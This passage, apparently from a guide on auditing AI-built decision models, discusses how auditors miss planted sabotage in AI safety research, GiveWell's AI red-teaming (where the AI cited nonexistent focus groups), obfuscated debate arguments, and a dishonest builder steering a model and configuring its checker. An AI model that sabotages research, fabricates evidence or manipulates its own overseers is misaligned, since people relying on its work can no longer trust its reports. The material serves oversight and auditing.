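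Auditors do less well when they have to judge whether the research itself is sound. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that all the human audits combined identified only about half of the planted faults, even counting partial identifications. Each of two AI models also identified only about half over two audits, counted the same way.

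#### AI critics at GiveWell

An auditor can't find missing considerations by checking claims against a record, but an AI may be able to suggest some. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for six kinds of programme. Staff gave AI models GiveWell's research and an AI-written summary of the academic literature. They told the AI to generate 20 to 30 criticisms, discard any that the research already covered, and keep the 15 that were most original and most likely to matter. Each review took about 75 minutes of staff time, most of it spent reading the results.

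About 15% of the criticisms were useful. Staff had the informal impression that the share had risen to about 30% by December 2025. Across the six programmes, they listed 17 issues that seemed worth a closer look. Six were new to them. They already knew about the other 11 but had not mentioned them in the material they gave the AI.

One of the new issues also applies to the network. GiveWell's model of treatment for malnourished children relied on their weight before and after treatment. The AI pointed out that programmes admit children when they are at their thinnest, so some would have gained weight anyway. Likewise, if the other region opened its network because of an unusually bad year, deaths would probably have fallen even without the network.

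Another criticism was that malaria vaccines might become less effective if resistant strains spread, which would be a kind of fade. GiveWell had not considered this. It has not seen malaria experts treat it as a major concern, but plans to look into it.

The AI was much less reliable on details. It cited nonexistent focus groups in Kenya and Malawi to support a reasonable concern about water programmes. It also estimated, without a sound basis, that certain problems could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15% to 25%. An auditor can use such a list to decide what to investigate, but she has to find the evidence and estimate the size of each effect herself.

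GiveWell doesn't report how many known problems the AI failed to mention, so an auditor can learn from the 15% how much of the output is worth reading, but not how many problems the AI missed.

Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, thought the exercise was worthwhile for programmes that staff had studied less, such as syphilis treatment, but not for bed nets or vaccinations, which they knew well. That is encouraging for audits of AI-built models, many of which concern questions that nobody in the organisation has studied closely. A reply titled *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* attributes the weak results to GiveWell's use of a single pass and offers a six-stage system with several AI agents. The system's builder wrote the reply, so its claims need independent testing.

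### Two theoretical limits

Some faults may be practically impossible to find even when the auditor can see everything. Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge made this argument about finance in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2010). A seller combines loans into derivatives that each pay out unless too many of their loans fail. The buyer can see which loans each derivative contains, but only the seller knows which loans are bad.

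Suppose one loan in ten is bad and certain to fail, and the others are safe. Each derivative contains 20 loans and stops paying if more than six fail. If the seller chooses the loans at random, a derivative has about a 0.2% chance of failing. But a dishonest seller can make some derivatives certain to fail by putting seven bad loans in each of them.

If the seller reuses the same bad loans in many derivatives, those derivatives will share more loans than chance would explain. With unlimited computing power, a buyer could find the suspicious group. But in a very large set of derivatives, that means finding a small, dense cluster in a huge network, and no one knows a fast way to do that. Arora and colleagues assume that no fast way exists. If they are right, full disclosure doesn't protect a buyer who has only ordinary computers.

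Nobody has proved that assumption, and real portfolios may contain patterns that make the search easier. Arora and colleagues describe derivatives with unusual payment rules that prevent this manipulation in their simple model, but they don't know whether investors would find these derivatives useful. A simpler defence would be to let the buyer assign the loans at random, so the seller has no choice to exploit. A funder does something similar when she fixes the time span and the list of costs before the AI starts work.

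The other limit is that a long argument can hide its flaw. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either decides who is right. The honest side should have an advantage, because it can point to a flaw in its opponent's argument and the judge then has to check only that step. But a dishonest debater can make an argument with so many plausible steps that its opponent can't find the mistake, even when it knows the conclusion is wrong, as Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020).

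For example, a quick test can prove that a large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime, divide its possible factors into a million ranges, and claim that each range contains none. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater may not know which. It could present the quick test instead, but many practical questions have no such test. If the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge can't distinguish its objection from the same objection made by a dishonest debater to a sound argument.

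Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, divides its main claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to challenge those probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues with a disputed claim. If the prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, it will struggle to show that reasonable probabilities are wrong.

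Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The main assumption is stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Close decisions are often unstable. If the network's 4,000 deaths averted were the product of ten quantities, lowering each by 5% would reduce the total to about 2,395 and put the stockpile ahead.

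#### A model of thirty lines

Neither limit matters much in a self-contained model of thirty lines. If every line had one defensible alternative, there would be 2^30 versions, or about a billion. At a million runs a second, a computer could try them all in about 18 minutes and list every combination that changes the recommendation. An auditor could also read every line, so a dishonest builder could not rely on the model's length to hide steering.

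But the auditor may still not know whether an assumption is true, just as the buyer of a derivative can see every loan in it but can't tell which ones are bad. For example, she can't find out how quickly the network fades, however much computing she does.

The limits matter again if a short model depends on a long one. One of the thirty lines might set the yearly effect at 400 because a 20,000-line AI-built simulation produced that figure. The auditor then has to audit the simulation too, or replace its result with a number she can trace.

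She can also ask for the shortest model that reproduces the main result. If a thirty-line version gives the same recommendation as the long one, she can concentrate on those thirty lines. If it gives a different one, she can add the missing parts back one at a time until the recommendation changes, then examine the part that changed it.

### Trust in AI auditors

For a model of 20,000 lines, the auditor will probably need help from an AI. The AI can read every line, but it may have the same blind spots as the AI that built the model, since AI systems make correlated errors even when they come from different developers. The auditor also needs to check the AI's reports, because the query-only audit of stroke models produced many false alarms.

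The auditor can find out which faults an AI is good at finding by testing it on copies of a model in which she has planted various faults from the table, along with a few clean copies. If it finds nine out of ten false numbers but only one out of ten missing considerations, she knows to look for missing considerations herself. The planted faults should differ in size, because an AI that notices a doubled cost may overlook a 4% change.

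Using two AI auditors also gives her a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose that after she removes the false alarms, the first auditor has found 12 faults and the second 10, with 8 on both lists. The second auditor found 8 of the first one's 12 faults, or two thirds. If its 10 faults are also two thirds of all the faults, there are 15 in total. The two lists contain 14 different faults, so about one remains undiscovered.

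This estimate assumes that the auditors find faults independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If neither AI ever questions a constant effect, the estimate won't include that fault. The true number of faults is therefore likely to be higher, especially if both auditors come from the same developer.

The order in which an AI auditor sees the material may matter too. The builder's explanation might persuade an AI as readily as a person, so the human auditor should first give the AI the code and the log and ask for its findings, and only then show it the explanation.

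If the auditor suspects deliberate steering, she needs to consider who controls the checking AI. Someone who configured the builder to favour one option could have configured the checker too. She should choose the checker herself, write its instructions and run it where the builder can't change its files.

### The auditor's own leaning

An auditor can steer a decision by choosing what to examine. The main faults she has found in the funder's model count against the network. She has questioned the assumption that the network's effect is constant, its running costs, and the study behind the figure of 400 deaths averted a year. Each point is fair, but she has hardly examined the stockpile.

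The model assumes that an outbreak will occur while the stockpiled medicine still works. If there is a 30% chance that the medicine expires first, the stockpile would avert only 1,750 deaths on average. The network would then be ahead again, because it averts 1,785 even with a 20% annual fade, the largest she has considered.

The auditor may have no preference between the options, and it was natural to look for weaknesses in the network first because the AI recommended it. But if auditors always question the recommended option more closely, their audits will tend to favour the alternative. An auditor who wanted the stockpile to win, or who felt she had to find something to justify her fee, could produce the same list of faults.

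She can reduce this bias by applying every test to both options and logging every test, including those that found nothing. For each fault, she should note which option it favours. If all the faults favour the stockpile, she should spend more time on the stockpile before she reports.

The funder can also hire a second auditor and hide the recommendation from him. For a stronger test, she can give the two auditors copies of the model that seem to recommend different options, and tell them afterwards that she did so. If one auditor lists faults in the network and the other lists faults in the stockpile, she should correct the model for both lists before comparing the options again.
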